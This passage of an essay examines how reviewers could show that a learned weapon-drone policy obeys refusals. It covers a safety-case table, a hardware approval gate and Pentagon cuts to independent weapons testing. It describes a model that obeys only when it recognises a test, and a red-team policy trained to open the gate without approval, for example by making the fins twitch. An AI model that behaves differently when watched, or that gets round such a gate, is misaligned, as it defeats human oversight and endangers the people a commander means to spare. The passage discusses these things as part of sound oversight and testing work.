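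Suppose a command-post model recognises 80 per cent of the 3,000 refusals as tests and obeys all of those for that reason. Only the other 600 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the upper bound on its rate of disobedience is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000. The reviewers won't know which 600 they were. They can make tests harder to recognise by building them from recorded message traffic or inserting them into ordinary exercises. They can also ensure that the model can reach a weapon only through the gate, which makes the test result matter less.

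### A safety case for the gate

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author makes one main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together support it, and attaches evidence to each. British regulators have required a safety case for each offshore oil and gas platform since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people.

The main claim about the drone might be that it launches a missile after at most one in a million refusals when it runs version 7 of the learned policy and flies within the approved conditions.

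| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing launches unless the gate closes its switch | Wiring inspection; launch commands sent with the gate turned off | A second path to the igniter |
| The gate closes its switch only for a valid, current approval | Outside engineers read the program; 3 million invalid requests | A mistake in the clock or the keys |
| The policy cannot disturb the gate | Separate battery; comparison of parts lists; tests with real fin motors | A shared part that nobody listed |
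| The policy seldom requests a launch after a refusal | Reward specification; 3,000 varied refusals with the gate bypassed | Retraining, unfamiliar refusals or recognition of the test |
| The missile stays unarmed if no valid answer arrives | Link cut, delayed and garbled at each step | An old approval that is still in force |

The third claim is the hardest to support because it covers everything the policy might do. To test it, reviewers could connect the real electronics to a simulator and train a second policy, rewarding it only for opening the gate without an approval. If the second policy succeeded, for example by twitching the fins until the gate computer restarted, the engineers would know what to fix. A long search that found no way to open the gate would be moderately good evidence for the claim, though training can miss a method that takes several unlikely moves in a row.

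Laying the argument out this way also helps reviewers decide which checks to repeat after a change. Retraining the policy requires new evidence for the third and fourth claims, but the engineers don't need to inspect the wiring again.

A safety case can miss serious dangers when the people who write it already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. The same could happen with a drone if the supplier writes the safety case and a busy programme office signs it. The case needs a critic with the time and standing to look for hazards it has left out.

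### The loss of test staff at the Pentagon

In the United States, the obvious critic is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which assesses independently of the armed services whether new weapons work. Under the directive, it also oversees the standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons and approves the operational test plans for those that are major programmes or otherwise on its oversight list.

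In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. It had recovered to 45 posts by September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some of the removed programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

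Hegseth's reasons were speed and cost. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his memo, which described some of the office's functions as "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory" and as an obstacle to deploying the best systems quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year, and in November 2025 he said the department meant to accept more risk in buying weapons in order to reduce risk in operations. This aim is reasonable in itself, because soldiers can also die while waiting for a weapon stuck in testing.

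GAO, the Government Accountability Office, concluded in June 2026 that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of those 173 weapon systems. Staff told the auditors that they were responsible for more programmes, often outside their own fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. Testing what a drone does when an enemy jams its link requires that expertise. The auditors warned of a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with unrecorded faults, but did not identify a case of this.

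Despite the cuts, the directive's testing rules apply whether or not a weapon is on the oversight list, and each service still has its own testers. But if the drone is not on the list, the service that wants it will judge its own evidence. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons, and its staff feared that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. Outsiders will also find the evidence harder to check. At the end of August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon had stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports.

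The Pentagon is building a different way to judge autonomous weapons. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that under the project, Hegseth's plan for creating the Autonomous Warfare Command, one joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote in October that the department would use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand.

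An exercise with real jammers and tired crews could give much better evidence that a drone obeys refusals than a simulator, depending on how judges score it. If they count destroyed targets and ignore whether drones obey orders to hold fire, a company gains nothing by making its drone obedient, and it may train the next version on the judges' formula. The judges could instead plant refusals in the exercise and disqualify any drone that attacks after one. Combat is a poor place to collect this evidence, because a failure may kill the people the commander was trying to spare.

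### Faster reviews for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of weapons and other equipment that stop hostile drones. He wrote that the department would remove barriers "so our warfighters can take down drones" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Unauthorised drones had been appearing over American bases, and the memorandum requires officials to treat a delay in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk.

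Under a Department of War memo, the armed services may not repeat a counter-drone weapon's safety review for the same configuration and use unless a material change has made it riskier in some new way. The department's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Officials must use relevant earlier test data, and can give interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The department stresses that the memo does not authorise breaking the law or compromising safety.

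Much of this is sensible. A second review of an identical weapon for an identical use would probably find little, and sharing test data could let the few available testers work on new problems. The targets are also drones rather than people, though an interceptor that attacked despite a refusal could still hit a police helicopter.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same configuration. If engineers retrain an interceptor's policy overnight on new pictures of drones, its hardware, name and mission stay the same, but the earlier refusal tests no longer apply to its current software. For a learned weapon, it would be safest to treat any new version of the policy as a material change until tests show otherwise. Testers could then repeat the refusal tests and keep the evidence about the wiring, which is much quicker than starting again.

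Testing 3,000 refusals at 10 minutes each in real time would occupy one simulator for about 21 days. A lawyer with a 10-day limit can read an existing test report but can't wait for a new test of this size. But the 10 days begin only when the lawyer has the necessary information, so a general counsel could decide that a learned weapon's file is incomplete without results on refusals.

These ordinary reviews matter more for counter-drone weapons than for most others, because supervised weapons that defend bases against equipment can be exempt from the directive's senior review. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo on 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new version removed a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a particular deputy general counsel and sends completed legal reviews through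 the counter-drone task force's legal adviser instead. According to a footnote, the change removes references to that deputy, so it may be only administrative.

The memo also changes weapons reviewers' incentives. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, according to ExecutiveGov, and the corrected copy has officials record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The announced terms include no similar duty for an official who approves a weapon. Approvals could require a signed explanation too, listing the number and kinds of refusals tested, which would take an official perhaps an hour to write.
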